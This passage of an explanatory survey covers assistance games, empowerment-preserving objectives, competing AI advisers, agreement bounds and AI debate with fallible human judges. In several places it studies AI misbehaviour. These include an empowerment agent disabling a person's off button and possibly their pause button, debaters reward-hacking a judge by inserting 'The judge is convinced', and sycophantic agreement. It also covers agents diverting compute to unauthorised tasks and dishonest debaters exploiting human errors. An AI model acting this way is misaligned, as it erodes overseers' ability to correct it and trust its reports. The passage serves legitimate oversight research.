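bits of information about which option is best. With 1,024 options and f at 10%, this is 8 bits. With two options the formula gives a negative number and rules nothing out. It is a simplified form of a result called Fano's inequality, whose exact form requires about 0.53 bits in that case. The necessary and sufficient conditions do not meet, so there are users for whom neither settles whether an agent can help.

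### Why a better learner can be harder to help

A person who does well without an agent may gain little from one, because their choices reveal little about their experiences. One user of the lunch agent might ask for the same restaurant again after a good meal and for the other after a bad one, a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift. Another might try each restaurant ten times and then always ask for the one that did better.

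| User's strategy | Enjoyable meals lost in 1,000, alone | With an agent that knows the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 86 | About 10 |
| Ten tries each, then the winner | About 25 | About 25 |

Without the agent, the first user keeps returning to B after every bad meal from A. But the agent can infer from each request whether the user enjoyed the previous meal. It can therefore try each restaurant 30 times, record which meals the user enjoyed, and then order from the better restaurant regardless of what the user requests. The second user's requests reveal only which restaurant did better in the trial. The trial picks the wrong restaurant about 8% of the time, and the agent has no evidence to correct the mistake.

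Chan and colleagues prove that, when every reward is either 0 or 1, a win-stay-lose-shift user helped by the right agent does as well as the best possible learner who sees every reward. The user need not choose sensibly, because a code in which one request means "good" and another means "bad" would also work.

An experiment tested this on simulated users who chose among four options over 50 rounds, with a neural network trained to assist each strategy. With help, win-stay-lose-shift users lost an average of 3.5 rewards compared with always taking the best option, close to the 3.2 lost by the best strategy without help. Help reduced their loss by 3.75 rewards, but reduced it by only 0.60 for users of Thompson sampling, a more sophisticated strategy that picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Across the strategies tested, the more information a user's first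 five choices gave about the best option, the smaller the loss with help tended to be (a correlation of −0.82).

The agent's assumption about how the user learns made a large difference. For users who picked the option with the best average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, an agent with the correct model added 2.13 rewards. An agent that assumed these users already knew their preferences lost them 3.95, and one that assumed Thompson sampling lost them 2.18. The simulations involved no real people, whose learning strategies are unlikely to match any of these exactly. The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift also depends on the agent's power to override requests. It shrinks if the agent must let the user act to observe them, because each observation then uses up one of the user's meals.

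Stronger guarantees exist for people who already know what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who knows their current preference, which may change each round, and an agent that sees only the person's action and the resulting reward. The paper gives efficient algorithms for both, and their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed policies would earn. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. But the person has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which is demanding for everyday choices such as ordering lunch.

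### What a learner's choices reveal

An agent may only be able to watch a person choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyses what such an agent can infer from a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero.

An agent can learn what to do from a person who is still learning what they want. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the agent copies the person's latest choice, its total regret is at most the person's plus 1. In a task with several situations, or states, the agent copies the person's latest action in each state, and the extra regret is at most the number of states.

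An agent that learns which option a user chooses may not learn how much the user values each one. Suppose a user orders from restaurant A every day rather than restaurant B. This user has no regret if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and also none if both are worth ½. The choices are identical in the two cases, so whatever values the agent infers, at least one will be wrong by ¼ or more in one of the cases, and more observations don't help. The agent can serve this user perfectly while A is open, but if A closes, it can't tell whether B is an equally good substitute or a place the user dislikes.

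This is a worst case over all no-regret learners, and some of them reveal much more. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can recover the average reward of every option from a single learner if the learner uses a suitable algorithm that the agent knows, and the reward of the best option is also known. One such algorithm tries all remaining options in turn and drops any whose average reward falls too far behind the leader's. The allowed gap shrinks over time, so the agent can infer how much worse an option is than the leader from when the learner drops it.

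However, if the learner is expected to try an option n times, the expected error in that option's inferred reward cannot in general be smaller than a constant divided by √n. Efficient learners rarely try bad options, so they reveal little about how bad those options are. A user who runs a trial of fixed length and then commits to the winner reveals only which option won, as in the lunch example.

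*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* obtains a bound from a different assumption. The learner is noisy-rational with respect to their current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the truth, so that their total error over t choices is at most f(t), which grows more slowly than t. The agent works backwards from how often the learner has picked each option to the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Once the learner has tried every option, then with probability at least 1 − ε the largest error in the inferred rewards after t choices is at most

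(2 ÷ (κ × β)) × √(2 × log(2 × A × T ÷ ε) ÷ t) + f(t) ÷ (κ × t)

Here A is the number of options, T is the total number of choices, and κ is the probability of the least likely option, either as observed so far or once the learner knows the true rewards. The first term comes from the randomness of the choices and the second from the learner's ignorance of the true rewards. The rewards are measured relative to their average.

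For two options whose rewards differ by 1, with β = 1, κ is about 0.27. If f(t) is √t and ε is 5%, the bound is 0.42 after 10,000 choices and 0.05 after a million. The bound is therefore of little use for one person's lunch choices, although the actual error may be much smaller.

The bound holds because a noisy-rational person keeps making mistakes that reveal how much worse the other option is, whereas a no-regret learner can stop making them. The paper acknowledges that no-regret learning is an imperfect model of bounded rationality, because the learner's estimates must eventually become exact. If a user never corrected a false belief about B, that assumption would fail, and the agent would learn the belief instead of the reward.

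*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) aims to infer such beliefs. Its method estimates how likely the learner is to pick each option, then infers how much better the learner currently believes one option to be than another. This requires knowing how uncertain the learner is, which in the paper's model depends only on the learner's starting uncertainty, the variability of the rewards, and how often the learner has tried each option.

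The method is reliable only while the learner is still exploring. Once they have nearly settled on a favourite, a tiny error in the estimated probability of choosing it is enough to make the inferred belief unreliable. Suppose the standard deviations of the learner's beliefs about two options add up to 0.8. In one version of the model, raising the probability of choosing the favourite from 70% to 70.09% changes the inferred gap between the options by about 0.002, while an equal rise from 99.9% to 99.99% changes it by 0.5.

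### Preserving options instead of inferring goals

An agent could also avoid inferring preferences and instead protect people's ability to reach whatever goals they turn out to have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula for this. A goal is any condition a person might want the world to meet, and a person's power is

power = log₂ of the sum of C(g)^ζ over every possible goal g

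C(g) is the probability that the person achieves g, discounted for delay, when they act as someone with that goal would. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can reach any of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If they can reach each goal only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and their power is zero, so people have more power when they can reach their goals reliably.

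The agent then combines people and times:

total power P = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξ × power) over all people

long-term power = −log₂ of the average of (the sum of γ^t × 2^(−η × P) over future steps t)^ρ

The average covers possible futures. The constant ξ gives extra weight to people with little power, η to periods when total power is low, and ρ to unlucky futures, while γ discounts later steps. If ξ = 1 and two people have one bit of power each, no increase in one person's power can make up for taking away the other's last choice between two options. The agent favours actions that lead to more long-term power for people, but it does not always take the top-scoring action, in case the formula or its model of the world is wrong.

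An agent that increases one person's control can reduce another's, so its objective should count everyone affected. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to increase a single user's control over a small simulated world, using a related measure of control. Depending on the setup, this reduced a bystander's control in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, for example when the agent moved an obstacle out of the user's way and into the bystander's.

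People's mistakes enter the formula through C(g). In one model Heitzig and Potham suggest, a person acts out of habit some of the time and is noisy-rational otherwise, with a β that depends on the situation. The agent then has a reason to bring about situations in which people choose well. It doesn't need to know anyone's actual goals, but it does need to know how people would act on each possible goal, and this can't be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions.

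A small experiment suggests that the idea can produce useful behaviour. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) put an agent in a grid with a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go.

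### When the agent asks for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham prove that such an agent will sometimes check an order before carrying it out. A person wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability e each time the agent asks. The agent acts only after k matching answers in a row, the original order included, and starts again if any answer differs. For each goal, the person's discounted chance of success is

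γ^k × (1 − e)^k ÷ (1 − γ^k × (1 − (1 − e)^k − e^k))

where γ is now the person's discount factor. An agent concerned only with the person's immediate power will most likely choose the k that makes this largest. With γ = 0.99, the results are:

| Chance of a wrong answer | Best number of confirmations (k − 1) | Chance that the agent finally does what the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 99% |
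| 10% | 1 | 98.8% |
| 30% | 2 | 92.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

Asking for confirmation is not worth the delay when people rarely make mistakes, and it is useless when their answers are random. The 2025 paper gives two confirmations for an error rate of 10%, but the later proof gives one. The proposition assumes independent errors, so it does not cover a user who confuses A with B and confirms the wrong order every time.

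The objective does not guarantee that people can stop the agent. In a numerical example, the agent's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the person has a noticeable chance of pressing a button that destroys the agent. The agent disables that button. It keeps a pause button working only if the person presses it less than about one time in eleven. A user who often pauses the agent by mistake could therefore lose the ability to pause it.

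### Are more options always better?

An obvious objection is that extra options can hurt people who choose badly. Heitzig and Potham have an answer for random errors. If a noisy-rational person wants one item on a menu of k, and values it at 1 and the others at 0, they pick it with probability exp(β) ÷ (exp(β) + k − 1). Their power is greatest when the menu has about

(exp(β) − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1)

items. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6. With 6 items the person gets what they want 60% of the time and has 1.1 bits of power. With 50 they succeed only 13% of the time and have −0.2 bits, less than with a single item and no choice at all. Older versions of this approach, which measure only how much a person's actions could influence the world, would offer as many options as possible.

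Systematic errors are harder to deal with. Suppose a user who wants salad eats cake 90% of the time when both are on the menu, while a user who wants cake always eats it. Ignoring delay, a menu with only salad gives the user 0 bits of power. Adding cake raises the sum in the formula from 1 to 0.1² + 1² = 1.01, which slightly increases the user's power, so the agent prefers the longer menu. But a user who wants salad now gets it 10% of the time instead of always. This happens even if the agent's human model is perfectly accurate about the temptation, because the formula gives the goals of eating cake and eating salad equal weight.

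Heitzig and Potham could reply that the agent also considers the future. If eating cake damaged the user's health enough to make many later goals unreachable, long-term power would fall, and the agent might not offer cake. Heitzig and Potham expect, but have not proved, that the agent will give people the means to harm themselves only if it believes they most probably won't do so. This reply does not cover temptations that waste an afternoon without reducing anyone's later options.

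They also suggest weighting each goal by the probability that the person has it. If the agent is 90% sure that the user wants salad, the salad-only menu scores 0.9 and the menu that also has cake scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, so the agent leaves out the cake. But the agent then has to infer what the user wants, and under many models of human behavior it will conclude that a user who keeps eating cake wants cake.

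## Can AI advisers bring a boundedly rational user to a good decision?

People can make a decision themselves and ask AI models only for advice, instead of letting an agent act for them. The models may still favour the wrong choices, for instance because the companies that build them profit from those choices. But a user can consult several models, and their biases may point in different directions. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues prove that competition between biased models can, under certain conditions, serve a user almost as well as one perfectly aligned model.

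### When the advisers' biases cancel

Suppose a doctor must choose between a new drug and the standard treatment. The drug is worth 0.6 to the 60% of patients who respond to it and 0.3 to the others, while the standard treatment is worth 0.45 to everyone. The doctor can't tell who will respond, but two AI models can. The drug's maker runs one model and overvalues the drug by 0.2 for every patient, while a competitor runs the other and undervalues it by the same amount. The average of the two companies' utility functions therefore equals the doctor's.

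| Who gets the drug | Doctor's average utility | Maker's | Competitor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| A third of the patients who respond | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| All the patients who respond, and nobody else | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

If the doctor can consult only the maker's model, the maker does best by having it reveal nothing. The drug is worth 0.48 on average and the standard treatment 0.45, so the doctor prescribes the drug to everyone. If only the competitor's model is available, the competitor does best by having it identify a third of the patients who respond to the drug and group the remaining responders with the patients who don't respond. In that mixed group the drug is worth 0.45 on average, so the doctor has no reason to prescribe it over the standard treatment. In both cases the doctor does no better than with no advice.

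With both models available, neither outcome can last. When everyone gets the drug, the competitor can raise its own utility from 0.28 to 0.42 by making its model reveal who responds. When only a third of the responders get it, the maker can raise its utility from 0.52 to 0.66 in the same way. Because the doctor's utility is the average of the companies', honest advice that helps the doctor also helps at least one company. In a Nash equilibrium no company can gain by changing its model, so the doctor must already get the full benefit of honest advice.

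The general condition is that some weighted average of the companies' utility functions comes close to the user's:

|w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂ + … + c − U| ≤ ε, for every option and every state of the world

The weights w are nonnegative and sum to one, c is a constant, and U is the user's utility function. In the example, both weights are ½ and ε is 0. If the competitor undervalued the drug by only 0.1, weights of one third for the maker and two thirds for the competitor would still cancel the biases. Nobody has to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

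The first theorem applies when one perfectly aligned model could show the user exactly which option is best. In every Nash equilibrium, the user's average utility is then at most 2ε below what that model would provide. The bound is 2ε because the weighted average can be off by ε for the outcome of honest advice and by another ε for the equilibrium outcome.

This works only if the companies react to one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and whose utility is the sum of the prosecutor's and the lawyer's. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each side plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the defence lawyer says that all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones are innocent. The judge then gets an average utility of 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone without listening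 to either side. Full information would give 2.

### A user who chooses with noise

The second theorem is about a boundedly rational user. In each round of conversation, the user truthfully reports how much they expect each option to be worth, given everything they have heard so far. At the end they make a noisy-rational choice, meaning they pick better options more often than worse ones.

A user who chooses noisily sometimes picks the worse option. Suppose the user correctly believes that two options are worth 0.7 and 0.5. With β = 10, they choose the better one 88% of the time and lose 0.2 the other 12%, for an average loss of about 0.024. Collina and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most log(n) ÷ β, where n is the number of options.

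| β | How often the user picks the better option | Average loss | Upper limit for any two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.090 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.024 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 99.995% | 0.00001 | 0.014 |

The limit grows slowly with the number of options. With β = 10 and 100 options, it is 0.46.

Noise in the user's choices also makes the proof easier. If the estimated values of two options change from 0.51 and 0.50 to 0.50 and 0.51, a user who always takes the best-looking option switches from the first to the second, while a noisy-rational user with β = 10 chooses the first 47.5% of the time instead of 52.5%. It therefore matters little which company's model gives the honest information, even if each leaves the user with slightly different estimates. The theorem now requires only that the user could learn roughly what each option is worth, rather than requiring an aligned model to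 identify the best option exactly.

Whether conversation can teach the user this much depends on how the user's information combines with the AI model's. Suppose a drug works if a patient has exactly one of two genes, and each gene is independently present in half of all patients. The doctor has tested for one gene, and the AI model has data on the other. Both estimate a 50% chance that the drug will work, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other's estimates, even though their combined information would show for certain whether it works.

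The theorem excludes such cases with a condition called information substitutes. Having the model's information must not increase how much the user's knowledge improves a prediction. Two noisy readings of the same blood test typically meet this condition, because the second reading adds less once the first is known. The two genes violate it because each is useless without the other.

If the condition holds, the user's average utility in every equilibrium is at least

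OPT − 2ε − (20z + 2δ) − (exp(40 × β × z) − 1 + δ) − log(n) ÷ β

OPT is the average utility of someone who has all the information the user and model hold between them and always chooses the best option. The chance that the user and model fail to reach agreement is at most δ. Otherwise, their estimates agree to within ζ, which is √(3n ÷ (K × δ)) after K rounds, and z is the cube root of ζ.

| Term | What causes the loss |
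|---|---|
| 2ε | No weighted average of the companies' utility functions matches the user's exactly |
| 20z + 2δ | The user's estimates differ from those they would make with all the information |
| exp(40 × β × z) − 1 + δ | The user's choices depend slightly on which model informed them |
| log(n) ÷ β | The user sometimes picks a worse option |

Longer conversations reduce the second and third terms towards zero, but they would have to be extremely long. For two options, 12,000 rounds are enough for the user and a truthful model to agree to within 0.1 with 95% probability. But the proof allows a larger gap between the user's estimate and the fully informed one. To guarantee that this gap is at most 0.1, the proof needs the user and model to agree to within one millionth, which takes up to 1.2 × 10^14 rounds. With β = 10 and ε = 0, the whole bound rises above zero only after more than 10^19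 rounds.

The third term grows as the user becomes more rational. Raising β tenfold cuts the loss from noisy choice tenfold, but keeping the third term constant then takes a million times as many rounds. The theorem therefore shows that the loss from imperfect conversation eventually disappears, but it gives no useful guarantee for a conversation of realistic length. Actual losses could be much smaller than the bound.

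### Choosing one adviser

The third theorem avoids this problem by having the user first evaluate every model, then consult only the one that offers the highest expected utility. A hospital, for example, might test several medical models and sign a contract with the best. In every Nash equilibrium, the user's utility is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would provide. This holds even if no conversation could reveal the best option exactly, and it doesn't require the two sides' information to be substitutable.

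The proof uses the same averaging argument. If the doctor has chosen the maker's uninformative model, the competitor can offer an honest one, win the contract and raise its utility from 0.28 to 0.42. Companies that lose the contract still care about the doctor's decisions, because those decisions affect their sales.

The user has to evaluate the models well, but not perfectly. If the user misjudges each model's value by at most η, then by the same argument the loss is at most 2ε or 2η, whichever is larger. In the doctor's case, honest advice is worth only 0.06 more than none, so a misjudgement of 0.03 makes the guarantee worthless.

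### Do real models' biases cancel?

Collina and colleagues tested the averaging condition on three data sets. For the first, they had a language model answer as an everyday person and score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS data set, and they treated its scores as the user's utilities. They created 100 advisers by rewording the instructions. The best weighted average of the advisers had about 52% less mean squared error than the best single adviser. For the second, the advisers predicted people's average ratings of films in the MovieLens data set, and the best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%.

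Both results held when the advisers had very different instructions, such as judging as a utilitarian or rating films as an action fan. The third data set contained answers to opinion polls from real people and from nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models again matched individual people better than any single model did, and the match generally improved with more models.

These tests support the idea that a market can be better aligned than its members. But they measure average squared error, while the theorems limit the largest error in any situation, apart from some situations that cannot arise in equilibrium. If every model misjudged a drug for one rare group of patients, the average error would barely change.

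The researchers also computed equilibria of the third game for small artificial markets and markets based on film ratings, with up to five or six advisers. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical limit, and in a few cases equaled it. Going from one adviser to two often improved it greatly. In about a quarter of the film markets, companies that took turns improving their offers reached a better outcome for the user than the worst equilibrium. Each simulated conversation had only one message, which the user interpreted perfectly.

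### What the theorems assume about users and companies

The averaging condition fails when every model has the same bias. Suppose both companies overvalue the drug by 0.2. Each then values giving everyone the drug at 0.68 and honest advice at 0.66, so neither gains by revealing who responds, and the doctor still gets 0.48. The smallest possible ε is 0.1, and the theorem guarantees only 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34, which is less than the doctor gets without any advice.

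One argument for the condition is that companies may all try to match the user's utility function and make random errors. Collina and colleagues prove that a large enough set of such models will satisfy the condition. With 10 options, 100 states and ε = 0.05, about 2,400 models are enough for 99% confidence. The proof requires the errors to be independent and average to zero, but real companies train their models on much the same text and use similar methods. In the MovieLens test, the simple average of all the advisers did worse than the best single adviser, which suggests that many of their errors were in the same direction. The 12 models in the shopping experiment by Sun and colleagues also shared a bias.

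The second theorem also covers only a narrow form of bounded rationality. The user errs only in the final choice, and only at random. Before choosing, they must interpret every message correctly and value each option accurately. Interpreting the messages requires knowing how each model behaves in every situation.

Systematic errors in those values can make competition harm the user. Suppose the doctor overvalues the drug by 0.2 after reading an enthusiastic article. The doctor now reports and acts on the same utility function as the maker. The averaging condition still holds, with all the weight on the maker, so competition leads the doctor to the decision that is best under that mistaken function. Everyone gets the drug, and the doctor's true utility is 0.48.

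All three theorems assume that companies fix their models' behaviour before the user consults them. This is realistic for a model whose weights stay the same after release, but not for an adviser that changes with each conversation. For any patient, the drug's maker prefers the drug and the competitor prefers the standard treatment, whether or not the patient responds to the drug. If the companies could decide case by case what their models tell the doctor, one model would always recommend the drug, the other would always advise against it, and the doctor would learn nothing. Collina and colleagues expect that such advisers will need a different theory. They also acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute, so companies may not reach one.

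With many users, the result depends on whether companies can adapt their models to each user. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, prove a similar guarantee for every user when companies can do this. They compare each user's outcome with the best that an aligned model could achieve using only information that all the companies have. If each company gives all users the same model, the models can reveal essentially nothing in some equilibria. A company may withhold a fact that would help one user because another would act on it in a way the company dislikes. A stronger alignment condition, with some further assumptions, restores the guarantee. In a test on the opinion polls, the errors under the stronger condition were about 40% larger.

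Companies may also compete for attention or sales instead of influence over decisions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El, 2025) found that optimising language models to win over audiences can erode their alignment, the opposite of what the theorems predict. The difference may come from how people choose, since users who evaluate models accurately reward good advice, while those who go by first impressions can reward flattery. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds a different limit in a model of firms whose AI agents divert computing power to unauthorised tasks. Diversion makes the remaining useful computing power more valuable, so market prices discourage it. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that everyone shares, which weakens this discipline.

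### How much communication does agreement take?

The second theorem relies on a user and a model reaching agreement through conversation. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much communication this takes among N participants (people and AI systems) with M objectives, such as honesty, privacy and helpfulness. The participants may start with different prior beliefs, but for each objective, all their estimates must come within ζ of one another with high probability.

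Nayebi proves that in the worst case they have to exchange at least about

M × N² × log(1 ÷ ζ)

bits, up to a constant factor. This applies to every method of communication, even if all participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. Precision is cheap by comparison, since going from a tolerance of 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of bits.

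Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable. The formula supports this only if the number of objectives is enormous. For one person, one AI system, a million objectives and a tolerance of 1%, it gives about 27 million bits to exchange, ignoring the constant. Two computers can exchange that much, about three megabytes, almost instantly. A person answering one yes-or-no question per second would need about ten months without sleep. But if every possible situation needs its own objective, the number of objectives can grow exponentially with the number of facts that describe a situation, and the information becomes too much even for computers to exchange.

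A large state space makes agreement costly even for a single objective. Nayebi proves a higher bound for participants who first have to reconcile their prior beliefs by a standard method, and whose messages each change those beliefs only gradually:

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1 ÷ ζ))

D is the number of possible states, and ν measures how far apart the prior beliefs are. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a patient, there are about a billion states. With ν = 0.1, D × ν is about 107 million, while log(1 ÷ ζ) is less than 7 for a tolerance ζ of 1%. If everyone starts with the same prior beliefs, ν is zero, and the large number of states no longer increases the bound.

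Nayebi gives a method that still always reaches agreement. The limit on the number of messages it needs is the sum of two terms, one proportional to D and the other to M³ × N⁷. The same limit holds if participants report only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact estimates.

### Limited computing power and noisy messages

People and AI systems cannot calculate exactly what each message implies, so Nayebi also analyses participants who can only evaluate individual cases and draw random samples from one another's beliefs. To interpret a message, a participant simulates what the other might have said in many possible situations. Each simulated reply depends on earlier simulated messages, so the number of samples needed multiplies with each message. If each step requires 100 samples, a conversation of ten messages requires about 10^20 samples (100^10).

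Nayebi proves an upper bound on the time this method takes, which is exponential in the number of states. Even for two participants with the same prior beliefs, one objective and a tolerance of ½, the bound exceeds 10^(10^13) steps if their conversation has to look almost like one between perfect reasoners. This does not show that people and AI systems need that long, and a better method might be much faster.

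This analysis allows very little random noise in the messages. For a tolerance of 0.1, the noise can spread over a range of at most about 0.005. The proof also needs the noise distribution to have a particular smooth shape, and Nayebi notes that uniform noise, where every error within the range is equally likely, is not enough. The theorem does not cover systematic errors, such as those of a person who always reports their estimates 0.1 too high.

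A separate lower bound shows that any method based on such sampling needs many samples to find rare dangers. If two participants disagree only about a situation that occurs once in a million cases, they need on the order of a million samples to discover the disagreement. If the probability of the dangerous situation falls exponentially with D, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with D. Nayebi infers that an AI system will always be able to find situations in a large state space where its reward function is wrong. The bound assumes that the participants sample without knowing where to look. A team that suspects a particular danger can construct examples of it directly, and Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on such safety-critical cases.

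In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi also recommended choosing a small set of objectives. The five-goal design for agents that people can correct is an example because its first four goals do not require agreement on everything people value.

### Agreeing without being right

Agreement means only that the participants' estimates are close. If a doctor and an AI model both learned about a drug from the same misleading trial, they may start with identical beliefs, agree without exchanging any messages, and both be wrong. When their prior beliefs differ, Nayebi's method finds beliefs they can share, but these need not be closer to the truth than their original ones. A doctor who correctly puts the risk of a side effect at 1% could end up agreeing with a model on a less accurate estimate.

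When the information-substitutes condition holds, close enough agreement brings the user's estimate near the one they would make with everything both sides know. That estimate can still be wrong if the evidence is poor. In the two-gene case, the condition fails and both sides agree on 50%, but they could solve the problem by sharing their test results instead of their estimates.

Participants can also agree on an average while disagreeing about individual cases. A doctor and a model may both predict that a treatment will help 90% of patients, but the doctor expects it to fail in older patients while the model predicts failure in those with kidney disease. They would disagree about whether to give it to a healthy 80-year-old. To prevent this, they have to agree separately about each kind of patient, which increases the number of objectives.

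Nayebi's participants report their beliefs honestly. A sycophantic model can appear to reach agreement much faster by repeating whatever estimate the user gives, and the user cannot distinguish this from real agreement by the numbers alone.

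## Can AI debate work when the human judge is systematically wrong?

A user who talks to a single AI model cannot tell real agreement from flattery. Debate adds a second AI system, which gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for questions too long or difficult for a person to check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards that system. Unlike competing advisers, the debaters need no stake in the decision.

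### How a large question becomes a small one

Suppose an AI system, Alice, claims that a long research report contains no errors. Alice supports this with ten narrower claims, one for each chapter. A second system, Bob, picks the claim that looks false. Alice supports that claim with ten narrower ones, and Bob picks again. After a third round, a single statement remains, such as "the figures in this column add up to 412". A person checks that statement. If it is true, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

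The full argument has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 such statements, but the person checks only one. If the report contains an error, at least one claim is false at every level, so Bob can follow the false claims down to a statement that the person can recognise as false. If the report contains no error, Alice can make every claim true, and Bob has no false claim to pick. When both play perfectly, checking one statement therefore gives the same verdict as checking all 1,000. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the board game Go, where one game between strong players is evidence of who plays better, although it follows only one path through the possible moves.

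If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long just to check. Real debaters have limited computing power, and an argument may contain a flaw that neither of them can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a version of debate for such arguments, in which one debater estimates how likely each of the other's claims is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Neither result helps if the human judge is wrong about the final statement.

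### What the theory assumes about the person

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that models the person as a random oracle, a black box that answers "yes" to each question with a fixed probability. The oracle may therefore give different answers to the same question. The task is a long computation that queries the oracle at some of its steps.

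1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is "yes".
2. Bob accepts this figure or objects to it.
3. If Bob objects, a program repeats that one step many times, asking the person afresh each time if the step needs a human judgement. Alice wins if the stated probability is close enough to the observed frequency.
4. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict.

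When the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least two-thirds, whatever Bob does. The number of human answers needed after an objection does not grow with the length of the computation, but the proof uses at least 192 × 150² × log 100, or about 20 million. In practice, an AI model trained to imitate human judges would have to supply most of these answers.

Random errors do no harm here, because the program compares frequencies over many answers, but this does not correct systematic errors. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that proofs of this kind treat the person's judgements as the definition of what is correct. If people wrongly answer "yes" to some question 90% of the time, an honest Alice has to report 90%. The theorem guarantees the verdict the person would have reached by answering every question,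 including the ones they get wrong.

### Ten wrong answers in a thousand

Suppose the person always misjudges 10 of the 1,000 statements about the report. The person would be wrong 1% of the time on a statement picked at random, but the debaters do not pick at random which statement the person checks.

A dishonest Bob benefits most directly from the person's errors. If the report is sound but the person wrongly rejects one true statement in Chapter 7, Bob can win every debate about this report by challenging Chapter 7, then the section containing that statement, then the statement itself.

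A dishonest Alice has a harder task, because an honest Bob will choose a path that leads to a false statement. Alice succeeds only if the person wrongly accepts that statement. However, she chooses how to break up the argument. If each way has an independent 1% chance of placing the error in a statement the person wrongly accepts, then the probability that at least one of 100 ways works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 ways, it exceeds 99%.

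Training rewards winning, so a debater can learn habits that exploit the judge without setting out to deceive anyone. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used an AI judge, a model trained without an opponent began to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Adding rounds of debate partly made up for a weak judge's disadvantage. AI judges can also err mostly in one direction. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that in 14 of 20 test settings, at least 70% of the judge's mistakes came from accepting wrong answers.

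### Letting one debater overrule the person

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol that tolerates some systematic errors by the human judge. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Errors in known places are easier to handle by other means.

In the modified protocol, Bob may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions before the debate. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob, rather than the person, answers it.

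With 1,000 questions and ε at 1%, Bob can mark ten. If Alice's argument relies on the person's ten errors, Bob marks those questions and corrects the answers. But Bob can also mark ten questions that the person answers correctly and give false answers. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that still holds when any ten answers are wrong. The argument about the report would fail because it needs all 1,000 statements to be true.

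An argument with some redundancy can succeed even if some answers are wrong. Suppose a claim counts as proved if most of 21 separate questions support it. If the person answers all 21 correctly, Bob can reverse ten of the answers and the other 11 will still be a majority. If the person's own ten errors also fall among the questions, Alice needs 41 questions. The protocol protects the person from false claims, but it also rejects true claims that rest on only a few judgements.

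Irving states this result for debaters with unlimited computing power, without proving it, and is unsure how much of it holds for realistic debaters. A list of every marked question would also be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether Bob marks each question that comes up. Random test questions would show whether the copy marks too many. The copy would need to have worked out in advance which questions matter, which could be very hard.

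### How high should the error rate be?

The assumption depends on which questions ε is measured on. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may produce questions that nobody would normally ask. If all of these fell within that 1%, the person would be wrong in every debate. Engineers can instead measure ε on the questions that debaters produce, which they can observe, but they then have to assume that people are reliable on unfamiliar questions.

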